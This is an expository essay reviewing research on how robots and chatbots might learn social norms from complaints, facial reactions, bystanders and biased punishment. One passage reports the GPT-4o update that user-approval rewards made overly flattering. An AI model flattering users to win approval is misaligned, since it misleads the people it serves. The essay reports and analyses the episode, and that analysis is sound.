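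The nurse's silence also becomes weaker evidence that the robot behaved correctly, just as silence meant little among diners who seldom scolded anyone. A robot that expects praise for each correct action may make the opposite error and take her fading interest as a sign that it has started to do something wrong. In a study by Ho and colleagues, people training virtual dogs also gave smaller rewards once the dog had performed perfectly for a while.

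The nurse's trust may be misplaced. In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, Chi and Malle (2024) randomly assigned people to teach a virtual robot or only supervise it over 15 trials. The experimenters controlled the robot, which went from making many mistakes to almost none. Teachers took more credit for its progress than supervisors did, and came to trust it more on other tasks. If real teachers feel the same way, they may stop checking on a robot because they have taught it, even if it has not learned what they meant.

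### Combining instructions with evaluations

Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, built a learner that people can teach with both instructions and evaluations. The learner moves around a grid of coloured cells and has to reach a goal without entering cells of a prohibited colour. When a person recommends a move, the learner changes how much it values each colour so that the move becomes more likely. When a person scores the move it has just taken, the score makes that move more or less likely.

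The teachers were programs that chose between the two methods at random. Learners did well with most mixtures. More instructions tended to mean fewer violations, and more evaluations tended to help learners reach the goal. The best compromise was about 70% instructions and 30% evaluations.

The learner's assumptions about the scores mattered more. In one version, the teacher scored the learner on where its behaviour would eventually lead, but the learner treated the score as a judgement of its last move. Learners that planned far ahead then reached the goal but broke many norms, while short-sighted ones broke few norms but rarely reached it. The same mismatch could easily occur in conversation. "Good" might mean "that step was fine" or "you're getting there", and a robot that confuses the two may learn that it is fine to cut through a prohibited room.

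*A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) proposes giving a robot a starting list of norms and then improving it through feedback. In one study, 80 people saw pictures of places such as a library or a restaurant and had a minute to type either what one is supposed to do there or what one is not allowed to do. They came up with about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than requirements per scene. In another study, 100 people took much longer to recognise prohibitions than requirements. Some prohibitions may come to mind only when a robot breaks them, so a designer who has asked everybody for norms beforehand will still need their complaints.

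### Complaints in conversations with chatbots

Chatbot users often object to a model's answers, mostly to get a better one rather than to teach the model. Researchers have tried to turn these objections into training data. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) presents a method that extracted more than 170,000 pieces of feedback from conversations with language models, and reports that training on them helped. Newer conversations tended to contain more feedback. *WildFeedback* (2024) also aims to align models using the feedback people give while using them.

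*WildReward* (2026) reports how common complaints are in 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a large collection of conversations. Each exchange consists of a request, the model's response and the user's next message. About 17% of those next messages contained negative feedback, such as pointing out an error. About 82% were neutral, which leaves roughly 1% for praise. Most of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous response, but 14% of them were relevant follow-up questions, which may be a mild form of feedback.

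More than 17% of responses may have displeased people. Every exchange in the sample includes another message from the user, so anyone who closed the window in disgust is missing. A user who moved on to a new request may have been satisfied or may have given up. As in the canteen, silence is ambiguous, but here the user has almost certainly seen the response.

What a complaint means also depends on why the person is talking to the model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares two datasets of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-chat-1M. WildChat users got free access to GPT models for everyday tasks in return for sharing their conversations. LMSYS-chat-1M users came to evaluate models and ranked pairs of anonymous answers. The evaluators' conversations were shorter and contained more odd or ill-defined tasks, and some evaluators may have complained just to see how the model would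 react. The paper describes user feedback in its subtitle as "noisy as a learning signal".

Training on users' reactions can improve a chatbot's responses but also make them more controversial. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) describes chatbots trained on signs such as whether the user replied, how long the exchange lasted, and whether the user seemed happy. Human annotators judged that several gave better responses than the original chatbot, one by 12 percentage points. But the chatbot trained to get a reply produced controversial messages most often, possibly because people often reply when provoked. Training on happiness and length together cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

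### Who is complaining?

*WildReward* also identifies a type of complaint that a learner should ignore, in which a user objects after the model correctly refuses to provide something it shouldn't. Like the diner who was told off about her tray, the user is the person a rule has stopped. A traveller would learn little about the canteen's rules from that diner's annoyance, since people generally dislike being told off.

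A learner could allow for this by estimating how often people complain about right and wrong responses of each kind. Suppose users complain about 60% of refusals, whether or not the refusal was right. A complaint about a refusal is then no evidence of a mistake. Suppose they also complain about 40% of wrong answers to factual questions and 5% of right ones. A complaint is then eight times as likely after a wrong answer as after a right one, so it is good evidence of a mistake. A system that gave every complaint the same weight would learn to correct its factual errors, but it would also learn to stop refusing, even when refusing was right.

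OpenAI had a related problem with users' approval. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI later gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

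OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users' feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that this feedback, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

The case is a problem for inferring norms directly from users' reactions. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery. Yet the small number of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it because of their reactions. Their approval did not make flattery acceptable under the Model Spec. Similarly, a thumbs-down from someone who wanted praise for a bad business plan would not show that the model had broken a rule by criticising it.

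Even if the Model Spec is only a company's policy, the thumb ratings may not have shown what users really accept, because users do not seem to have accepted the flattery for long. OpenAI decided that the model was misbehaving after two days of monitoring that included users' feedback, and it thanked the people who had spoken up. The ratings and the complaints may have differed because users give a thumb to a single answer, while somebody who complains that a chatbot flatters people is objecting to how it treats everyone. Users may also have enjoyed the flattery at first and tired of it within days.

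OpenAI responded by giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help if people come to regret having been flattered. But it does not turn a preference into a norm, because someone could stay satisfied for years with a chatbot that helped him cheat other people.

### From displeasure to a prohibition

Malle and colleagues say that a behaviour is a norm only if enough members of a community follow it and demand it of each other. Putting milk in coffee is a widespread preference, because many people do it but don't demand that others do. Queuing in a coffee shop is a norm because people do demand it. Malle and colleagues add that a reinforcement learner's reward does not distinguish norms from preferences unless somebody designs it to. For example, an angry customer lowers the reward whether the robot has jumped the queue or forgotten the milk.

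What the customer says can help to separate these cases. With "I asked for milk", he appeals to what he wanted, while with "there's a queue", he appeals to a standard that binds everybody, including him. But people also present their wishes as rules. A user whose request the chatbot has refused may well write "you're supposed to help me", which takes no effort to type. The customer's appeal to a rule is more convincing if he also makes it when the rule works against him, for instance by sending the robot to the back of the queue when it tries to serve him first.

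A claim is stronger evidence when the speaker has nothing to gain from it. Suppose Baxter thinks there is a 0.4 probability that a mug belongs to Casey. Casey says "that's mine" 90% of the time when the mug is hers and 20% of the time when it isn't, so her claim should raise the probability to 0.75. A colleague who doesn't care what happens to the mug says "that's Casey's" 50% of the time when it is hers and 2% of the time when it isn't. His claim should raise the probability from 0.4 to 0.94, even though he speaks up less often than Casey. Similarly, a complaint from somebody in another queue is better evidence of a rule than a complaint from the person who lost their place.

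Chatbots rarely get this kind of support, because usually nobody else is in the conversation. A developer could show the exchange to other people and ask whether the complaint was fair. OpenAI's expert testers played roughly this role before the GPT-4o update, since they were judging the model's behaviour and not looking for advice or comfort. Some reported that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI later regretted giving more weight to the users who liked it. But the testers had not singled out flattery, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. Like the woman shaking her head in the park, they showed that something was wrong but didn't identify the problem.

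## Learning from bystanders' faces, gaze and gestures

Most passengers in the Athens metro said nothing about the litter, but some may have frowned or glanced at a friend. A learner that could read such reactions could learn from people who would never complain. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out that people react with gestures, facial expressions and sounds anyway, so a robot could use these reactions to improve without burdening anyone.

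Learning a norm from a bystander's reaction is hard because it takes four steps, and each can go wrong. Suppose a robot that clears tables in a canteen reaches across a man's plate for his neighbour's tray, and he grimaces. The robot first has to notice the grimace, which it can't do if he has a hand over his mouth. It then has to work out that he is reacting to its arm rather than his food. It has to read the grimace as disapproval, although he may be surprised or amused, or in pain because the arm hit his elbow. Finally, it has to conclude that reaching across people's plates breaks a norm, although he may just dislike robots. If the robot has an 80% chance of getting each step right, given that it got the earlier ones right, it has a 41% chance of getting all four right.

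Psychologists have mostly studied the last two steps, with expressions that participants could hardly miss. Roboticists have mostly studied the first.

### What people infer from an angry face

Hareli, Moran-Amir and colleagues (2013) found in *Emotions as signals of normative conduct* that observers infer a group's norm better when the group responds to an act with anger than when it responds with sadness or no emotion. They explain this with appraisal theory, which holds that emotions come from how people evaluate events. People are sad when something unwelcome happens, and angry when it also conflicts with their idea of how others should behave. An observer who sees anger can therefore infer that a norm was broken, much as inverse planning infers a motive from a choice.

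*A cross-cultural study on emotion expression and the learning of social norms* (Hareli, Kafetsios and Hess, 2015) repeated the experiment with 1,135 people in Germany, Greece, Israel and the United States. Participants imagined that they were guests at a charitable order's tea ceremony and saw three photographs for eight seconds each. In the first two, a member held the cup with both hands while the others looked on without emotion. In the third, a member used one hand, and the others looked angry, sad or neutral. Some participants saw the reverse, where the group's custom was to use one hand.

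Participants then rated from 0 to 6 how far the last drinker had broken a norm. The average rating was 3.82 when the group looked angry, 3.17 when it looked sad and 2.24 when it looked neutral. In Greece, though, sadness was as good a sign of a violation as anger.

Far fewer participants could say what the norm was. When asked how to behave in the spirit of the group, about 48% of Germans described the right way to hold the cup, against 30% of Israelis, 29% of Americans and 15% of Greeks. The question didn't mention a norm, so some may have known the answer and written about something else. But many seem to have seen the disapproval without being able to tell the reason for it. Participants did better when the group's custom was to use both hands, which is unusual in all four countries, though mainly when nobody looked angry.

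Participants who saw more anger in the faces were also more likely to identify the norm. Hareli and colleagues take this to mean that seeing anger helps people learn. Part of the correlation may arise because participants who had already noticed the change of grip had a reason to read anger into an ambiguous face.

The type of emotion may also suggest why people object. Heerdink, Koning and colleagues (2019), in *Emotions as guardians of group norms*, gave 174 Dutch participants a story about friends sharing a platter of fried snacks. Elsa greedily eats one after another while Hanna watches with either anger or disgust. When Hanna said nothing, participants thought the group would consider Elsa selfish in either case (5.42 out of 7 for anger and 5.18 for disgust). But they were more inclined to think the group found eating so many snacks distasteful if Hanna was disgusted (4.28) than if she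 was angry (3.15). A learner could use this difference to guess what else the norm covers. The group probably also minds people finishing the wine if Hanna is angry, whereas it may mind people licking the serving spoon if she is disgusted.

The story described Hanna's emotion in words, so participants did not have to read it from her face. Heerdink and colleagues also ran studies with video clips, and again found that anger pointed relatively more to unfairness or harm and disgust to impurity. *Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures* reports that both emotions also affect which sanctions people consider appropriate. A bystander who looks angry may therefore support a rebuke that she would not deliver herself.

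In *Affective observation guides expectations about others' emotional reactions to unfamiliar action outcomes*, Ganzetti, McEllin and colleagues (2025) tested whether people use one onlooker's reaction to predict another's. They showed 24 people photographs of somebody performing an action and an onlooker who looked angry or neutral. A second person then performed the same action, and participants had two seconds to choose which of the two expressions a new onlooker would have.

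When an action had a puzzling result, such as a stick in a balloon, participants expected a new onlooker to be angry 77% of the time if the first onlooker had been angry, and 43% of the time if the first had been neutral. For familiar actions, such as peeling potatoes, the figures were 42% and 13%. Ganzetti and colleagues conclude that people generalise anger to new onlookers only when the action is unfamiliar, because participants expected anger more than half the time only in that case.

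Compared with a neutral face, an angry one multiplied the odds of expecting anger by about 4.4 for unfamiliar actions and 4.7 for familiar ones. This suggests a simpler description, in which the angry face was roughly equally strong evidence in both cases, but participants were already much more confident that nobody minds familiar actions such as peeling potatoes. A Bayesian learner would behave the same way, although an average over 24 people doesn't show how any of them reasoned.

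In two further experiments, with 20 people each, participants again generalised anger at unfamiliar actions. They generalised happiness about these actions only when the experiment included no familiar ones. In all three experiments, participants had little information besides the first face and had to choose between two answers. They also predicted a feeling rather than a rule, and one can expect people to flinch at a stick in a balloon without thinking that anybody forbids it.

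When people's reactions conflict with what they do, observers sometimes give more weight to the actions. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* reports this finding in its title.

### Bad manners and technical faults

Real reactions are messier than photographs of angry faces. Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies*, examined 201 videos of 137 people with robots that served drinks, assembled toys, asked for directions or learned a task by hand. They found 578 situations in which something went wrong. They classed 427 as violations of a social norm, such as asking for directions again after receiving them, and 151 as technical failures, such as dropping an object. They then counted people's reactions, and the averages per situation differed:

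| Reaction | Norm violation | Technical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Laughing aloud | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Looking at the experimenter | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Saying something to advance the task | 0.37 | 0.24 |

The differences are real but of little use for judging a single reaction. People smiled 1.5 times as often during technical failures, but norm violations were almost three times as common, so about two-thirds of the smiles came during norm violations. A robot that took a smile to mean it had not violated a norm would usually have been wrong. Giuliani and colleagues think people smiled because they were frustrated, and cite an experiment in which 90% of participants smiled while struggling with a deliberately annoying web form.

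One customer at the robot bar smiled and sometimes laughed while the robot kept asking his companion for an order. After the experimenter announced a system error, the robot went on asking, but the customer stopped smiling and watched the experimenter. His gaze fitted the average pattern, but his smiling went against it, because people smiled more at technical failures on average. His case shows that people's reactions to the same act can depend on how they explain the act. They often have to guess at the explanation. In *Helping or watching it happen*, a study of robot failures in a turn-taking game, participants didn't know the technical causes of the problems and relied on what they knew about ordinary social behaviour.

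"Norm violation" is also a broad term here, covering any departure from the usual script of an encounter, including a robot bartender mishearing an order. Customers may find that tiresome without thinking the robot did anything forbidden, and they may even enjoy it. In a later study by the same team, people liked a robot with deliberate faults better than a flawless one, according to *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots*, a workshop report.

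In all 578 situations, Giuliani and colleagues counted only 39 shakes of the head, 40 nods and 21 instances of pointing. Such gestures might seem easier to interpret than smiles, and Savarimuthu and colleagues' simulated agents simply recognised a disapproving shake of the head, but people seldom made them. They moved their eyes and heads far more, often looking back and forth between the robot and another person or an object. Gaze can help a robot link a reaction to an act, since a man who was looking at his soup when he grimaced probably wasn't grimacing at the robot's arm, but it is less useful for judging whether he minded.

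People laughed and smiled much more in company. They laughed aloud 0.22 times per situation when they could see the experimenter and 0.01 times when they couldn't, and they smiled about twice as often in groups as alone. So people seem to direct many of these signals at one another, and a robot alone with somebody will see fewer of them. The comparison is rough because the studies also differed in their robots and tasks.

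### Training machines to notice a reaction

Cui and colleagues recorded people's faces as they watched a software agent perform a task imperfectly, and trained a neural network to estimate from their expressions how well the agent was doing. The network could rank events in the task by how good they were, use live reactions to improve the agent's behaviour, and judge a robot arm's movements in a different task. This was an early demonstration that a machine can learn from facial reactions, though what it learned was how well a task was going when the designers had already set the goal.

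Later researchers focused on detecting mistakes. The detector in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022) failed in two trials where participants didn't react, and raised false alarms in two others where people reacted to everything because the robot was new to them. It also responded when somebody took a hand away from their face. Most importantly for learning norms, it couldn't distinguish reactions to good actions from reactions to errors.

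Bremers, Parreira and colleagues (2023) made a larger collection of reactions, described in *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI*. They showed 46 videos, most of them of humans and machines failing at tasks, to 54 people and recorded 2,452 webcam clips of the viewers' faces. The ERR@HRI competitions then gave researchers shared data for testing detectors. The first, described in *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (2024), used recordings of 23 people with a robotic well-being coach.

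*ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) used conversations between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant, and labelled errors in two ways. There were 414 occasions on which the machine departed from its design, for instance by interrupting or failing to answer, and 224 on which the user tried to interrupt or correct the machine because it wasn't doing what they expected. The two sets overlap, but users did not react to every error, so a detector that detected reactions perfectly would still miss some of the machine's mistakes.

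The third competition, in 2026, reused the 2023 webcam clips. In *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*, Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026) describe a baseline neural network that predicts from video frames whether the person is watching a failure. They trained it on 36 people and tested it on nine others. Its balanced accuracy was 50.4%, barely better than chance. Three teams submitted valid entries, and each beat the baseline in at least one task, but the paper does not give their scores.

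Another task in this competition was to read faces before anything had gone wrong. Twenty-nine people watched videos that stopped just before the outcome and predicted whether it would be good or bad. A robot that could read such expectations might stop before it offended anyone. The baseline's balanced accuracy on new people was 57.2%, where chance is 50%, so it got only a little useful information from their faces.

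A better camera position may help. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, put a neckband on 30 people, with two infrared cameras pointing up at the chin and cheeks, and could use the data from 25 of them. A neural network turned the images into measurements of 52 facial movements and the angle of the head. A second network used these measurements over time to decide whether the wearer was reacting to a failure. The results below are for people whose reactions the detector had not seen in training, except in the last row:

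| Input to the detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Webcam images | 51.5% |
| Facial movements measured from webcam video | 60.6% |
| Facial movements measured from the neckband | 65.8% |
| The same, after training on 5% of the wearer's own reactions | 84.7% |

About 58% of the frames showed people watching videos without failures, so a program that always answered "no failure" would have been about 58% accurate. The neckband's 65.8% is a modest improvement on that.

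The last figure looks much better, but it doesn't show how well the detector would recognise a wearer's response to something new. The researchers chose the 5% at random from all of the wearer's reactions, so the detector could have trained on one moment of a man's response to a falling robot and been tested on the next. It is still plausible that a detector should learn each person's habits, as Loftin and colleagues' algorithms learned how each trainer used silence.

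### Surprising or forbidden?

These detectors learn from labels that mostly record whether something went wrong. *Why the face?* defines an error as an action that didn't go as intended, such as a robot falling over at football or a person crashing a lawnmower. This definition counts a robot's fall as an error, although nobody forbids it, but wouldn't count a robot taking a stranger's sandwich if it did so as planned.

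Cao and colleagues come closer with their user's perspective, because an interruption shows that somebody objected. But the label covers every mismatch with what the user expected, including wrong guesses about their tastes. For example, people also interrupt a voice assistant that recommends a museum they have already visited.

So even a perfect score in these tests would not show that a machine could learn norms from faces. To find out, researchers would have to vary surprise and permissibility separately. They could film a canteen robot doing things like these:

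| | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | Wipes a table | Blocks the fire exit, as it does every lunchtime |
| Surprising | Balances a tray on its head | Takes a chip from a diner's plate |

The researchers would first ask one group of people to rate how surprising each act was, so that they could match allowed and forbidden acts for surprise. They would then record the faces of a second group watching the acts. A detector of surprise would respond to both surprising acts (bottom row), and a detector of disapproval would respond to both forbidden acts (right-hand column). The test should use new people and new acts, since a detector might otherwise learn only how people react to a particular act, such as stealing chips.

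Differences between the acts themselves could still affect people's faces, because a tray on a robot's head is funnier than a stolen chip. A stricter version would show everyone the same video of the robot taking a blue cup. Half the viewers would know that anyone may use the blue cups, and the other half that they are reserved for patients. Since the robot's movements would be identical, only the rule could explain a difference between the two groups' faces. Viewers who know the cups are reserved may also be more surprised when the robot takes one, so they would first have to watch it do so often enough to expect it.

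If a detector could tell the two groups apart, faces would contain information about what is forbidden. Otherwise, a robot might still use faces to notice that something had happened, but it would need another way to find out whether anybody minded.

### False alarms

Failures are common in the data researchers use to test detectors. They made up 87% of the test clips in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* and 42% of the frames in the neckband study. A robot that clears tables should fail less often than that.

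Suppose diners look at the robot 1,000 times in a day, and it has just done something wrong on ten of those occasions. A detector that classifies 67% of reactions correctly, roughly the neckband's accuracy for new people, will catch about seven of the ten errors if it is equally accurate with and without an error. It will also raise about 327 false alarms, so only 2% of its alarms will be genuine. With 85% accuracy, about what the neckband achieved with personal data, the share rises to only 5%, so a robot that changed its behaviour after every alarm would mostly be changing things that nobody minded.

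Robots that hold conversations go wrong more often, so a larger share of alarms are genuine. Cao and colleagues counted one departure from the design every 2.3 minutes. They also ranked detectors on a simulated live stream, where false alarms lower the score, which is a more realistic test than sorting separate clips.

Several bystanders can help too. At 85% accuracy, one reaction multiplies the odds of an error by about 5.7. If three people reacted independently, the probability of an error would rise from 1% to about 65%. But people in a canteen look at each other and laugh because their friends are laughing, and a dropped plate can make the whole room turn round. In these cases, three reactions provide little more evidence than one.

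A robot could also respond to a reaction by asking whether it did something wrong. The system in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) watches faces and listens for reactions, and also lets users report errors in words. But if a robot in the canteen asked after every alarm, the answer would be no about 19 times in 20, even with the better detector. People would soon lose patience, as Ayub and Wagner feared they would with Pepper.

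### The cost of being watched

People may react without effort, but a robot that learns from their reactions has to watch their faces all the time because it can't predict when somebody will grimace. Cao and colleagues protected the users in their recordings by releasing only measurements of their faces, heads and speech. Parreira and colleagues released identifiable videos so that teams could train detectors on the images directly, but the teams had to sign an agreement not to pass the videos on or use them for anything else. The people in both sets of recordings had taken part in a study, unlike diners who simply come in for lunch.

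Better accuracy may also require more intrusion. If a detector needs examples of each person's reactions, the robot has to recognise its regular customers and keep a record of their faces. The neckband avoids filming the whole room, but it needed about five minutes of calibration for each wearer and is sensitive to changes in lighting. Few people seem likely to put one on for a meal.

People who would never complain may have good reasons for keeping quiet. A junior employee who says nothing when the boss jumps the canteen queue may be relying on nobody noticing her expression. If the robot stores her expression, the boss might be able to look it up.

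## Enforcement that is biased, or that does not reflect what people approve

Canteen staff might scold only students for leaving their trays, even though everyone also dislikes it when professors do it. These scoldings are sincere but don't represent everything people disapprove of, so a fairer sample of rebukes would help a learner. Neither a fairer sample nor more rebukes would help if nobody in the room minded about trays and the staff scolded people to get even with them or to impress the manager, because those scoldings would express no shared disapproval.

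### Punishing people for cooperating

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play the same game for money. Players in groups of four each received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared project. Each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every player, including the contributor, so the group received 1.6 tokens while the contributor lost 0.6. Each player therefore earned the most by contributing nothing, even though the group earned the most when everyone contributed everything.

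In one version, players saw what the others had contributed and could then pay to punish them. Each token they spent took three from the target, and nobody found out who had punished them. The same four people played ten rounds.

In all 16 cities, some players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Such punishment was rare in Boston and most common in Muscat and Athens. In some cities, players punished these people as harshly as they punished those who had contributed less than they had. Cities with more of this punishment had lower contributions (a correlation of −0.90). Players in Boston contributed 18 tokens on average when they could punish each other and about 9 when they couldn't, whereas players in Athens contributed about 6 either way.

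A learner watching a game in Boston could reasonably assume that a player who lost tokens had probably given too little. Where players punish generous and stingy people about equally often, a loss of tokens is very weak evidence of what the group disapproves of.

Herrmann and colleagues think that revenge explains much of this punishment. Players who had lost tokens to punishment in one round generally spent more in the next on punishing people who had contributed at least as much as they had. They didn't know who had punished them, but they had reason to suspect cooperators. If Herrmann and colleagues are right, much of this punishment was a response to what had happened to the punisher a round earlier. A learner that searched the target's latest acts for an offence, as Savarimuthu and colleagues' agents do, would find only a generous contribution.

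Some of these punishments may still have expressed a standard, since the game recorded what players did and not what they thought people ought to do. A player might think that nobody should stand out, or might want the target to give even more. In most cities, players who had given more received less punishment, which fits the second motive. The definition also counts two players who each gave one token as cooperators relative to each other, even though one of them might think that both should have given ten.

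Herrmann and colleagues had one separate measure of approval, from surveys that asked people in each country how justifiable they considered tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging. Students punished cooperators more in countries where people considered these acts more justifiable and where the rule of law was weaker. A learner with this information about a country would have reason to rely less on punishments there.

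### Scolding people to look sincere

People also enforce views they don't hold. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, invited students to a wine tasting. Wines A and B came from the same bottle, and wine C was the same wine with vinegar in it. Each student rated the wines after seeing the ratings of four other tasters, who were simulated by a computer. All four praised A and rated B even worse than C. A sixth taster, also simulated, then gave A and B the same high grade.

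Of the 51 students whose data survived, 27 rated B below A. The students then graded one another's ability as tasters, and half believed the group would see their grades. Students who had gone along with the majority gave the lone dissenter worse grades than they gave the majority when the grading was public, but better grades when it was private.

Some of those 27 may simply have tasted a difference, since 11 others rated B above A without encouragement. A similar explanation is less likely in a second experiment, in which 76 students read a nonsensical essay attributed to an invented Harvard professor. Students who graded it privately gave it 1.56 on average, on a scale where an A is 4 and a C is 2. Those who graded it publicly, after four simulated admirers, gave it 2.73. Students who had praised the essay then graded the one simulated critic lower than the admirers when grading publicly,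 but about the same when grading privately.

Willer and colleagues argue that people who have conformed to win approval worry that others will detect their motive, and criticise dissenters to seem sincere. A third experiment, in which 45 students guessed what somebody who had publicly praised the essay really thought of it, suggests that this works. On average, they guessed 7.73 out of 10 if he had also marked down a critic of the essay, and 6.31 if he hadn't.

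In these experiments, participants lost nothing by criticising the dissenter, and an opinion about wine is not quite a rule about conduct, as Willer and colleagues acknowledge. In a pilot with 18 students, participants refused to go along when the majority praised the wine with vinegar in it. People may therefore need some doubt about the right answer, or much stronger pressure, before they enforce a view they don't hold.

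A whole group could end up enforcing a norm that few of its members believe in. In a computer model by Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), a very small number of true believers can start a cascade in which everyone else conforms and enforces the norm to seem sincere. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan write in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that, by this argument, groups would keep enforcing a norm for as long as they had insecure members with something to prove. Their title suggests some doubt about the argument.

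The traveller became much more confident of a norm when a second diner scolded somebody, but two people who feel the same pressure to look sincere are not a coincidence. Suppose she thinks three kinds of canteen equally likely:

- Diners mind about trays, and somebody scolds 30% of the people who leave them.
- Nobody minds, but each diner thinks that the others do, and somebody scolds 25% of offenders to look sincere.
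- Nobody minds and nobody pretends to, and somebody scolds 5% of offenders out of bad temper.

If she hears two different diners scold people, the probability that nobody minds or pretends to mind falls below 2%. But the probability that diners really mind is only 58%, and there is a 40% chance that they are pretending. Even if she heard ten rebukes and knew the rates of 30% and 25% exactly, there would still be a 14% chance that they were pretending.

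She would learn more from what people do when nobody can identify them. Suppose the canteen has an anonymous complaints box. If diners who mind use it for one tray in ten, and those who only pretend to mind use it for one in a hundred, a single complaint favours real disapproval by 10 to 1.

### Is an insincerely enforced norm still a norm?

The traveller might reply that none of this matters to her, because if she leaves her tray, somebody may scold her, and the scolding will be just as unpleasant if the scolder is pretending to disapprove. Leibo and colleagues would agree that the group has a norm, and so would Bicchieri. Willer and colleagues also call these "unpopular norms" rather than imaginary ones.

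The reply is right that a norm can exist here on some definitions, though not on that of Brennan and his co-authors. But on any definition, the learner is wrong to conclude from the rebukes that diners disapprove of abandoned trays, because they only believe that the others do.

Willer and colleagues cite Prentice and Miller's finding that most college students were less comfortable with heavy drinking than they believed others were. Suppose a chatbot for new students learned from how people tease non-drinkers. It could correctly predict that a sober student would be teased. If it also told new students that people there think everyone should drink, it would be mistaken, and it would add to the pressure that keeps the teasing going. The same mistake would lead it to make bad predictions about what students do alone, or how they would vote in a secret ballot on alcohol-free events.

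### Who gets away with it

Whether people show genuine disapproval can depend on who broke the rule. Molho and colleagues found that the offender's power matters. Group membership matters too. Willer and colleagues cite work by Shinada, Yamagishi and Ohmura, who showed that people are more likely to pay to punish members of their own group for failing to cooperate than to punish outsiders. People may disapprove of an outsider's behaviour but not think it worth paying to punish. They may also fear retaliation, which Herrmann and colleagues suggest might happen when the punisher is an outsider. A learner that saw outsiders go unpunished might therefore wrongly conclude that the rule didn't apply to them.

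Groups also differ in their metanorms, the norms about who may sanction whom, and how. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) asked 22,863 people about ten scenarios, such as somebody taking too much of a shared resource or wearing headphones at a funeral. Participants rated how appropriate the behaviour was, and how appropriate it would be to respond by making an angry remark to the person, gossiping about them, avoiding them in future or doing nothing.

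Almost everywhere, the worse people thought an act was, the more appropriate they thought it was to respond with an angry remark or gossip. The same was true, less strongly, of avoiding the person who did it. These responses therefore seem to express disapproval in very different societies, which is encouraging for learners.

The response with the highest average rating was doing nothing in 31 countries and an angry remark in the other 26. In 17 of those 31, gossip was the highest-rated sanction. Gossip was more acceptable in countries where physical confrontation (a correlation of −0.72) and avoiding the offender (−0.57) were less acceptable. People in richer countries tended to be more tolerant of gossip and less tolerant of physical confrontation.

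A learner that learned to recognise disapproval in a country where people respond with angry remarks would therefore underestimate it in a country where they gossip instead. Eriksson and colleagues used convenience samples, and most of the violations were minor, so their ratings may not hold for serious offences. But people also reported using each response more in countries where it was more acceptable, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.60, so the differences are probably not just in what people say.

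Not every difference in sanctioning comes from metanorms, though. *Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions* (Chen-Xia, Betancor and colleagues, 2023) compared 398 people in the United Kingdom, Spain and China. Chinese participants exerted more social control over people who behaved uncivilly than British participants did, and they also considered those people more immoral. A learner that treated the extra sanctions as only a difference in sanctioning style would miss a real difference in disapproval.

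### Overestimating outrage online

On social media, a learner can see many more reactions than in person, but the sample is unrepresentative. *Morality in the anthropocene* reports that immoral acts people learn about online tend to provoke more outrage than those they witness in person, which suggests that the online acts are more extreme. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that a small number of politically extreme users write most of the political posts people see.

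Their own studies found that readers also misjudge the posts they do see. They used software to find people who had just tweeted about American politics, and wrote to them within 15 minutes to ask how outraged and how happy they had felt. 333 tweeters took part. Other people then read the tweets and guessed how the tweeters had felt. In three studies, readers overestimated outrage by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, but did not overestimate happiness. Readers who used social media more to learn about politics overestimated outrage slightly more. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that the original data mistakenly included duplicated observations, but the results held up after he corrected this.

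Brady and colleagues could not fully separate two explanations. Readers may have seen anger that wasn't there, or writers may have expressed more anger than they felt. In the second case, the readers understood the words correctly, and the writers were rather like the students who marked down the dissenter in public.

In a further experiment, 523 people read one of two simulated newsfeeds. The people who wrote the tweets in each feed had reported the same amount of outrage, but one feed contained tweets whose outrage earlier readers had greatly overestimated. People who read that feed rated the network's outrage at 5.82 on average, against 3.53 for the other feed. A difference was expected, because the researchers had chosen the tweets for their effect on readers. But 5.82 was also higher than the average of 5.30 that earlier readers had given the same tweets one by one, which suggests that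 people judge a group mostly by its angriest members.

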